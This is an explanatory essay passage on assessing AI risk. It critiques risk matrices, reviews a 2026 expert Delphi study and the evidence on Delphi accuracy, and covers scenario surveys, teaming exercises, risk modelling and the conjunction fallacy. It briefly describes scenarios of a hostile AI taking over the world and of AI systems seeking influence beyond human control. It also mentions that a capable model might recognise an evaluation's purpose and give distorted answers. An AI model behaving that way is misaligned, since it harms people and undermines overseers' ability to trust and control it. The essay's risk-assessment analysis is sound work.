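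*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes several mathematical faults in risk matrices. One is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%, because very different risks can end up in the same cell. In the British bands, for example, a 6% chance and a 24% chance both score 4.

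A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from Cox that compares two fuel leaks under an American military standard. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, so the second leak is ranked as the higher risk because each spill is larger. But the first leak loses 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much as the second.

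According to Cox, a matrix can do worse than chance if the more likely hazards tend to be the less severe ones. Suppose a matrix has only two bands for probability, divided at 50%, and two for damage, divided at £500,000. A hazard in the lower band for both is low priority, and a hazard in the higher band for one of them is medium priority.

| Hazard | Probability | Damage | Priority | Probability × damage |
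|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | £350,000 | Low | £140,000 |
| B | 60% | £150,000 | Medium | £90,000 |
| C | 10% | £650,000 | Medium | £65,000 |

The matrix ranks A below both B and C, although A has the largest expected loss. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would be more accurate, because it would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), summarising Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common because many organisations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones. A list of AI dangers that ranges from voice-cloning fraud to a nationwide power cut is likely to show the same pattern.

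These examples assume that risks should be ranked by expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick rejected that assumption, and a ten-pound spill might well do more damage to a stream than the same amount released in tiny drips. Someone who worries mainly about the worst cases could reasonably put C first, but the matrix doesn't produce that ranking either, because it gives B and C the same priority.

Cox's other objections don't depend on expected loss. People have to choose one severity band for an event with uncertain consequences, such as a coach crash that could cause a few bruises or several deaths. Two users may also reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. The priorities are a poor guide to spending too, because they leave out what each precaution costs and how much it would help. Printing a tide table might be worth doing before tackling a bigger danger that nobody knows how to reduce.

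Krisper also has a basic objection to multiplying the scores. Scores from 1 to 5 are an *ordinal scale*, which puts things in order but doesn't show how far apart they are, so multiplying them isn't a valid calculation. The school scored the crash 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, the tide 5 and 2, and the allergic reaction 4 and 3. Multiplying these scores put the allergic reaction first. Now suppose each step up in severity means ten times as much harm, so the severity scores become 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The tide then gets 20,000, the crash 10,000 and the allergic reaction 3,000. With the same judgments, the allergic reaction drops from first place to last.

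London's column scores are ordinal too, so adding them has the same weakness. People dislike choosing the extreme values on ordinary scales, and on a matrix they can put every scenario near the middle. The forced grid prevents this because it makes them place some in the end columns.

Krisper wants organisations to replace risk matrices with numerical estimates, given as ranges to show uncertainty. Cox asked only for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind the ratings. Cox's request is easier to meet for AI, where many of the quantities are guesses, but an honest guess of "between 1% and 20%" is still more informative than a yellow cell in a risk matrix.

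### Asking 272 experts for probabilities

The Delphi study published in June 2026 comes closer to Krisper's advice. Saeri and colleagues ran it online in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed every round. The experts rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

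For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm twice. The first time, they assumed "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new AI-specific precautions. The second time, they assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Between rounds, they saw charts of the whole panel's answers and anonymous comments.

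An expert's answer can be reduced to one average by numbering the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and multiplying each number by its probability. Suppose an expert gives the levels 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20%. The average severity is:

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.20) = 3.45

The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were these.

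| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
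| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The first risk covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether somebody misuses them or the system goes wrong. The third covers harm from people who deliberately use AI as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, and a case where an AI system helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong in either.

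The order of these five means very little. Three of them tie, and the gap between first and fifth is 0.05 on a five-point scale. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap. Saeri and colleagues calculated those intervals by *bootstrapping*, drawing many simulated panels at random from the real answers and measuring how much the average varies. A wide interval means that a different selection of similar experts might have given a noticeably different average. We can't assume a 95% probability that the interval contains the true chance of catastrophe, because the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

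Average severity is also a poor guide to the worst cases. Another expert might assign a 55% chance to "substantial" harm, 45% to "severe" harm and zero to the other levels. The average is again 3.45, but this expert sees no chance of catastrophe, while the first puts it at 20%. The numbering has the same fault as the school's scores, since on the financial scale each of the middle levels covers losses about 100 times larger than the level below.

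This affected the study's own ranking. Under business as usual, AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of its designers or users had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. It missed the top five, while false information made the list with a lower chance of catastrophe. A list of worst cases would be better ranked by the chance of catastrophe, with average severity as a secondary measure.

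The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These figures can't simply be combined into an overall chance, because the risks aren't independent and one disaster could count under several headings. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the catastrophes all happened together or not at all, the combined chance would be no higher than that of the likeliest one, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined figure and warn against inferring one.

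Saeri and colleagues also explain that 10% is a reference level for comparing the risks rather than an objective threshold, and that small changes to the definition of catastrophe could move some risks across it. Elsewhere in the paper, they rely on the figure more heavily, writing that under many risk management frameworks a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable and would probably trigger mandatory precautions. Such frameworks depend on a reasonably reliable estimate of the risk, but they acknowledge that the panel's averages only summarise what its members believe.

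### What precautions are worth

When experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, their average severity scores fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competition, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for AI with conflicting goals. Every risk still had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

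Precautions may work best against the risks with the biggest falls, but Saeri and colleagues give two other possible explanations. Precautions against those risks may already be under way, or the figures may have fallen further because they started higher, since a risk that starts at 6% can't fall by ten points. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The figure for competition fell by more than half of its starting value, and the figure for dangerous capabilities fell by a little less than half.

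The experts also had to decide for themselves what "pragmatic" meant. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that naming a specific budget or policy would anchor the experts' answers. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing by companies, and another a binding treaty. The comparison therefore shows that the panel expected sensible precautions to help, but a government could not use it to choose a particular law.

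Each set of figures depends on an assumption about policy, so forecasting what will happen would also require the chance that each assumption comes true. If the two assumptions were equally likely and nothing else were possible, the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be about 17%.

### One large answer among many small ones

All the panel's probabilities are means, and a mean can misrepresent what most people think. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a disaster. Nine say 2% and one says 90%. The mean is:

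(9 × 2% + 90%) / 10 = 10.8%

Nobody in the group believes the risk is close to the mean of 11%. The median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order, is 2%. A headline that "experts put the risk at 11%" would report the mean correctly but misrepresent what the experts believe.

The mean and median can also differ widely in real surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. The organisers of the later event asked their own audience a similar question. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The choice of average made little difference for this audience, but both averages were far higher than the researchers',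 which shows that the result also depends on who is asked.

Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the extremes and differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. Some of the averages may therefore depend heavily on a minority with high estimates. The data are public, so anyone can check this by calculating the medians.

The median can be the worse choice when one expert knows something the others don't. If nine experts answer 2%, the median stays at 2% whether the tenth says 3% or 100%. On the beach trip, only the nurse knew that the ice-cream van sold nuts, and her warning would affect the mean but not the median. It is safer to publish all the answers, or at least both averages, and to find out why the unusual expert disagrees. When nine answers are 2% and one is 90%, that reason is more useful than either average.

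### Which route to disaster?

Experts can also rank scenarios by assuming that a disaster has happened and estimating how it came about. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, did this with researchers in AI safety and governance. In August 2020, they contacted 135 people and received 75 responses. They asked each of them to suppose that AI had caused an *existential catastrophe*, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what people value, and to estimate the probability of five scenarios:

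- one hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world
- many AI systems learn to seek influence during training, and people lose control of them
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about
- AI makes a war between humans far worse
- somebody deliberately misuses AI

The survey also included an option for any other scenario, which had a median of 20%. The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, so the researchers had no clear favourite among them. Most of the alternatives that respondents named had no public write-up.

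Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. They had little confidence in their own answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and his colleagues concluded that the less familiar scenarios needed more research, because the hostile takeover had received far more attention than the others but did not seem much more likely.

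The survey also shows a disadvantage of medians. The six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, even though the options are supposed to cover every possibility. If each person's answers add up to 100%, the means will too, but the medians need not. The researchers also later acknowledged that the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive. For example, a war might begin with somebody misusing AI.

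The results don't measure how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can give the same answers as someone who puts it at one in two, because both are told to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among the scenarios. This made the question suitable for people who disagree about the overall danger, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that the respondents all worked in AI safety and governance. Earlier surveys had asked AI experts in general.

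The rankings from the 2021 survey and the 2026 Delphi study can't be used to confirm or contradict each other. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked about catastrophes within five years that would cause at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and didn't ask their experts to assume that such a catastrophe would happen. A danger could cause most catastrophes of that size but hardly any existential ones. For example, a wave of cyberattacks on banks could easily cause more than $100 billion in losses without threatening humanity's survival.

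### Does the Delphi method make experts more accurate?

Saeri and colleagues put their experts through three rounds because repeated, anonymous feedback is supposed to improve their judgements. Dalkey's early experiments at RAND supported this, and researchers ran many more tests in the following decades. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the results. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. They beat *statistical groups* in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Members of a statistical group never communicate, and the researchers average their answers.

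The first result is a good reason not to have a committee agree on a probability in a face-to-face discussion. The second matters more for judging the Delphi method itself, because averaging separate answers takes one questionnaire instead of three. Rowe and Wright considered Delphi's advantage over statistical groups modest. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, such as one in which people discuss their estimates before giving final answers in private.

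Counting wins also gives narrow and large victories equal weight, and the studies tested different things. Most used students, often with almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. A student who has no idea will sensibly move towards the group's average, but if everybody else was guessing too, the average may be no better. Real experts have more reason to keep their first answer. In a 1971 experiment, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own field, and less accurate on questions outside it. Experts in the 2026 study could skip unfamiliar risks, and this result supports giving them that option.

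The feedback experts see between rounds also matters. In two studies from the 1980s, people who saw feedback did no better, and possibly did worse, than people who just answered the same question again. The feedback in such experiments was usually only an average. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared kinds of feedback by giving some people averages, some other participants' reasons, and some nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the rest, but when they did, they tended to move closer to the truth. Those who saw averages made larger changes that didn't tend to make them more accurate, because people who see only an average feel pressure to conform and have no reasons to assess.

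Extra rounds tend to bring estimates closer together, but they don't always make them more accurate. One study found that accuracy increased up to the third round and then declined, and another found improvement up to the fourth. Rowe and Wright advised that three rounds are generally enough, and warned against adding more to force a consensus when experts have good reasons to differ.

The 2026 study followed most of this advice. It had three rounds, and experts saw one another's reasons as well as the distribution of answers. Its groups of 34 to 163 raters were much larger than the five to 20 people Rowe and Wright suggested, which probably did no harm beyond the extra work. To save time, the organisers pre-filled each person's previous answers. This made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so some experts may have stuck to their first estimates.

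None of these experiments closely resembles the AI experts' task, because the researchers could check the answers. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that expertise is more useful for assessing the present than for predicting change. The method may help AI experts correct misunderstandings and notice arguments they had missed, but its record with almanac questions doesn't justify trusting a figure such as 21.5%.

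As an outside check, Saeri and colleagues compare their panel's averages with those on forecasting platforms and describe them as broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". That means within a factor of ten, so a panel average of 20% would count as consistent with a platform average of 2%.

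## What panels do with a chosen scenario

A ranking shows only which scenarios worry a group most, so to work out how to stop one, a panel has to break it into steps. For example, "Criminals use cloned voices to get past banks' telephone checks" is detailed enough for a vote, but it leaves out most of the sequence. First, criminals obtain a recording of a customer's voice and some account details. They use the cloned voice to pass the telephone check. A member of staff then transfers the money, and it disappears before the bank can freeze it.

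Panel members can then ask whether each step follows from the one before. Someone who has worked in a call centre might say that staff can't make large transfers without a colleague's approval. If nobody can think of a way round that, the scenario shrinks to a series of small thefts.

A panel can also use the steps to identify warning signs. Criminals would probably fail many checks before they passed one, so a bank that counted failed checks might notice the problem earlier than one that counted only stolen money. Defenders may be able to intervene at several steps, and the best step to target need not involve AI. A bank can't stop people from cloning voices, but its staff can hang up and ring the customer on the number on file.

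How well a panel does all this depends partly on the format.

### Opposed teams

Assigning people to red and blue teams, as in Arizona, makes it somebody's job to find fault. A participant who thinks a colleague's defence is hopeless can then say so without seeming rude.

Neither side has much reason to question the scenario itself. A red team told to make voice cloning more harmful is unlikely to point out that thieves would do better to steal passwords. Nobody decides which side was right, and the resulting arguments and replies are of little use to outsiders unless somebody publishes them.

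### Role-play: Intelligence Rising

In a role-play, each side faces opponents who can react. In July 2017, Shahar Avin, who had taken part in both the Oxford and Arizona workshops that February, tried out a role-playing exercise on AI strategy with two researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He and others developed it into Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build very advanced AI. The game is mainly for teaching, but *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an early paper on it, also lists finding critical decision points and gaps in research among the game's aims.

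Players form four teams. Two run governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two run technology companies. Each turn, a team makes up two policy actions and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and they can keep some secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

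This is more realistic than taking turns to speak. Arizona's red team heard the blue team's defence before replying, but real rivals often have to act without knowing each other's plans.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Some storylines recurred. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it in private. Teams very often stole their rivals' AI models or research secrets. Countries losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and teams often cheated on them.

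The stories from the game are good raw material for scenarios, because the players were pursuing goals rather than trying to imagine a disaster. They are weak evidence of what real governments would do. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show that a race is likely. Facilitators also decide whether an improvised action succeeds. The three facilitators whose experiences the study reports had helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They acknowledged that they had steered the stories, explicitly and implicitly.

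The evidence from the games has other limits. The facilitators had completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they had regularly compared notes, so their recollections were not independent. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and many came from circles already interested in its risks. Some players also struggled with the acting, and even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

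### Violet teaming

*Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, November 2026) describes a workshop in which the same people proposed a technology, looked for ways to misuse it and then planned safeguards. Violet teaming combines the attacking and defending roles and adds the question of how people and institutions would use the technology in practice.

The subject was AI for *biosurveillance*, which here means continuously checking samples from people and the environment for any dangerous microbe, including unknown ones. The organisers put the experts into groups of four or five and tried to include in each group someone who knew the field, someone who knew the technology, someone who had run or advised government programmes, and someone who worked on security.

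The groups first played an advisory committee to the US Department of Defense and chose the AI capabilities that would help biosurveillance most. They then played a well-funded group planning a biological attack and decided whether the capability they had just proposed was worth acquiring. In the last session, they played government officials who had to deploy the capability while dealing with the weaknesses they had found. Each session included about an hour of discussion and ended with a short debrief.

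At the time, people in policy discussions often warned that AI tools for biology could help create more dangerous pathogens. The groups concluded that the capabilities they had proposed would be of little use for this, and that an attack using them would be more complicated than one using other methods. They identified other dangers, such as tampering with the monitoring system to cause false alarms or destroy people's trust in it.

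The groups may have reached this conclusion because they had to decide whether an attacker would want the technology at all. A red team that only has to make an outcome worse can ignore that question.

Some of the safeguards were simple. One group worried that an intruder could make the system display a false laboratory result. Better security would make this harder but not impossible, so the group proposed telephoning the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, policy experts noticed that a promising plan needed legal powers that the agency in the scenario didn't have, and the plan was changed during the exercise. Batalis and colleagues thought that participants discussed misuse more openly because they knew they could try to fix the problems later.

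All this comes from one pilot, and its organisers wrote the report. They had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether opposed teams, or an ordinary discussion among the same experts, would have found the same problems. They don't report how many people took part. Participants who had spent an hour choosing a capability may also have been reluctant to decide that it was dangerous. Batalis and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing on other subjects and with other experts. Their finding about misuse applies only to the hypothetical capabilities in the exercise, and doesn't show that AI tools for biology are generally safe.

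### Choosing a format

| | Opposed teams | Intelligence Rising | Violet teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One team makes the outcome worse and the other prevents it | Teams pursue the goals of rival governments and companies | Each group proposes a capability, considers its misuse and plans safeguards |
| Order | In Arizona: chair, blue team, red team, then everyone | All teams choose at once, then the facilitator announces the results | Every group works through the three tasks in the same order |
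| Output | Arguments for and against possible defences | A story of how events unfolded, and experience for the players | A revised proposal with safeguards |

Role-play seems best for scenarios that depend on rivals' reactions, such as Arizona's war scenario. Violet teaming suits a technology that somebody is likely to build anyway, if its design can still be changed. Opposed teams are the easiest to organise, and an organiser could improve them with little effort by having the red team explain why an attacker would choose this method over a simpler one.

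### Turning a scenario into a risk model

Once a panel has agreed on the steps, it can build a *risk model* from them, which estimates how often a scenario would happen and how much harm it would do. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models. One method they reviewed, developed by Malcolm Murray and others, combines how often somebody starts an attack, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage a successful attack would do.

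For four steps, the chance of success is:

P = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁, A₂, A₃)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures below for the voice-cloning scenario are invented.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Criminals obtain a recording and account details | 50% |
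| The cloned voice passes the telephone check | 20% |
| A member of staff transfers the money | 40% |
| The money disappears before the bank freezes it | 50% |

Multiplying these gives each attempt a 2% chance of success. If criminals make 2,000 attempts a year and steal £5,000 each time they succeed, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.02 × £5,000, or £200,000 a year.

The panel can then use the model to estimate how better AI would change the expected loss. If better cloning raises the chance of passing the check to 60%, the loss triples to £600,000. If cheaper tools also double the number of attempts, it reaches £1.2 million. If the bank then starts ringing customers back, and this reduces the chance of a transfer from 40% to 4%, the loss falls to £120,000, less than before the technology improved.

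These results depend on how accurate the estimates are. If every probability in the table could be half or twice the true value, the true chance of success could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 32%. Murray's method therefore uses ranges from the experts. A computer repeatedly picks values from these ranges and calculates the loss each time. The results show how widely losses vary and how likely they are to exceed a given threshold.

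### When steps succeed or fail together

Most current models treat the estimates for different steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one part of a cyberattack is probably good at the others too.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and experts think next year's AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at such attacks. A good system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and a bad one has a 10% chance. The whole attack then has about a 33% chance of success, because a good system would complete it 66% of the time and a bad one almost never. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 50%, across all four steps gives only about 6%, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

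A *Bayesian network* can include such connections. It is a diagram of the factors that influence one another, with probabilities for each combination. A factor with only ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Experts would have to guess most of them, and the extra detail could make the result look more accurate than it is.

Many participants in the workshop doubted that complicated models were worth the trouble with so little data. They expected to need several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of a bank's yearly damage but both show that ringing customers back works better than improving its voice check, and the bank could act on that result.

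Using more models can't make up for missing scenarios. Participants thought that many current methods effectively give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. A low total risk estimate may mean only that the panel missed the most dangerous route. A lower bound can still help a bank choose between precautions, but it can't show that an AI system is safe.

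### Finding experts and checking their estimates

The person who supplies a number for the table needs to understand both the subject and the AI. A fraud investigator may know how call-centre staff behave but not how quickly voice cloning is improving, and an AI researcher may have the opposite gap. Jackson and colleagues report that experts with both kinds of knowledge are especially scarce, and that workshop participants thought both were necessary for meaningful estimates. Generalists with good forecasting records might help with some questions, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to questions such as how much an AI system would help with one step of a cyberattack.

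Validating a model is even harder because there are no past AI catastrophes to check it against, whereas insurers can check a model of flood damage against past floods. Waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the model. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, estimates of the damage vary widely, and it is often unclear from the records whether the attackers used AI.

Participants did not solve this problem, but they suggested some partial checks. Researchers can vary one estimate at a time to see which ones change the answer. They can also test a single step experimentally, for example by giving some novice hackers access to an AI system and comparing their results with those of novices without it. Such an experiment might show that one number in the table is wrong, but it can't show that the steps are the right ones.

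Participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions and update the model when important evidence changes. If the bank's figures assume that cloned voices sound slightly unnatural on the phone, the release of a better voice-cloning model is a reason to recalculate straight away.

### Language models as substitute experts

Because experts are scarce, some researchers have asked language models to stand in for them. This is cheap and quick, and Jackson and colleagues cite promising results in which the models' risk estimates correlated strongly with human experts' estimates or known answers.

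Correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. If experts give three risks probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, a language model's answers of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with theirs but are ten times as high. If the experts are wrong, a model that agrees with them exactly is wrong too. Another cited study found that language models were biased towards situations well represented in their training data, and that different models gave inconsistent answers.

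Workshop participants disagreed about using these estimates. Some worried that there is little evidence the method works, but there was also strong interest in testing it. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is circular. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and give distorted answers. Officials may also trust a human panel more, even where a language model forecasts better.

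Fifty answers from one language model to the same question are also less independent than answers from 50 experts, because the model's answers all come from the same training. Organisers who use language models should report the models' estimates separately from the human ones, and test the models on similar questions with known answers. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining them with human oversight. Murray and Jackson had each developed one of the two main modelling methods in the report, and Murray's work had used simulated experts, so they were partly assessing their own methods.

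### What the EU code requires

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to writing scenarios. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models (AI models that can do many different tasks). The experts who led the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the underlying rules, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

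Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

A company that signs the code must first identify its model's *systemic risks*. These are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models, such as serious threats to public health or security. The company must then develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, but it decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. The code defines a scenario only as a situation in which the risk might materialise. It doesn't require a worst case, a time horizon or a workshop, although it lists expert panels among the ways to gather information.

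The company must then build on those scenarios to model the risk. The code defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The methods must be at least "state of the art", meaning at the forefront of research and beyond best practice. This standard is hard to apply because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, there is no consensus on what counts as state of the art.

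Next, the company has to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may use numbers, but a risk matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" is also acceptable. A company could therefore comply with the code by using the kind of matrix that Cox criticised.

The company must set its own criteria for acceptable risk. These are usually levels of capability, to which it may add risk estimates, so the estimate need not determine whether the company releases the model. The company must take its analysis into account and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including doubts about how accurate similar assessments have been. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and assess it again before going ahead.

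Some companies already do similar work. To judge whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, Anthropic maps possible attackers, their methods and the resulting harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company practice with the code.

Companies that sign must report the results of their risk modelling to the EU's AI Office, along with their assumptions about how people will use the model. They need to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that are commercially sensitive or whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Outside experts may therefore be unable to check whether a company has left out a worse scenario.

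## How imagining a scenario changes its judged likelihood

Experts who estimate a scenario's likelihood have usually just read it, written it or argued about it. Any of these can change their estimate, even though the event is no more likely than before. Detail tends to make a single scenario seem too likely, while a short list makes whatever is missing from it seem too unlikely.

### The conjunction fallacy

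On the school trip, "a pupil drowns after the tide cuts off a group" can't be more probable than "a pupil drowns", because every day that fits the first description also fits the second. For any two events, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Rating the combination as more probable is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

The best-known test is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They told 142 students in British Columbia about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who joined anti-nuclear demonstrations when she was studying philosophy. They then asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% picked the second.

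According to Tversky and Kahneman, people answer such questions by *representativeness*, meaning how well a description matches the picture they already have. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. Adding details to a description can improve the match even though it can't make the description more probable.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. To rule this out, the researchers changed the first statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. In a new group of 75 students, 57% still rated the combination as more likely. Training in statistics reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. On a similar version, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

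People who knew the subject made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes breathlessness and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors judged an unlikely symptom together with a likely one to be more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

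The test most like a workshop took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur that year. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. (These are geometric means, which a few very large answers distort less than ordinary averages.) The forecasters rated the two events together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one.

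Unlike the students who read about Linda, each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The question may have made some forecasters consider an invasion of Poland for the first time. If they then thought it fairly likely, they were right to raise their estimate, and the other group's 0.14% was too low because that group hadn't thought of Poland. By the conjunction rule, at least one of the two averages must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the rule alone.

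Imagining a scenario may correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had thought about how the event could happen. Workshop organisers therefore shouldn't assume that imagining a scenario always inflates the estimate.

### Five likely steps

Suppose a panel considers a scenario about an electricity grid. Each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
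|---|---|
| Criminals obtain an AI system that can find flaws in industrial software | 70% |
| It finds a serious flaw in the grid's control software | 49% |
| The attack gets past the operator's monitoring | 34% |
| It shuts down several cities during a cold week | 24% |
| Repairs take more than a fortnight | 17% |

Nothing in this story is surprising, and a reader who finds each step likely may well conclude that the whole story is likely, though it has only about a one in six chance. Each of the later steps lowers the story's overall probability by only a few percentage points, but it also answers a question that a reader might otherwise have raised.

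Adding a motive is especially effective at making an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described Mr. P., a secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction, to 171 students and gave them a list of things the police might find out about him to rank by likelihood. For half of the students, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". For the other half, it included the same killing with a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict. In the second group, 50% did, although a killing for one particular reason can't be more likely than a killing for any reason.

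In problems like this, a cause raised the judged probability if it explained the event, seemed fairly likely in itself and was not obvious. A good workshop scenario has the same qualities. An obvious cause adds less because people have already thought of it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the Istanbul forecasters about a 30% fall in American oil consumption, mentioning a dramatic price rise increased the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%.

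The bias can start to affect selection when organisers apply the entry rules, because extra steps in a scenario help it pass a plausibility test. It matters most when experts score likelihood, because by then the best-written scenarios have had the most attention.

### Changing the question

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. In this original version, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. The researchers then tried three alternative versions on new groups.

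| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages, with no extra question | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 11% |

Organisers could ask experts for the chance of a two-week grid blackout from any cause, then for the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on the grid, and finally for the chance of both. An expert who gives the highest number for both together can then see that the answers are inconsistent. Organisers could also ask how many of 100 similar grids would suffer such a blackout over five years.

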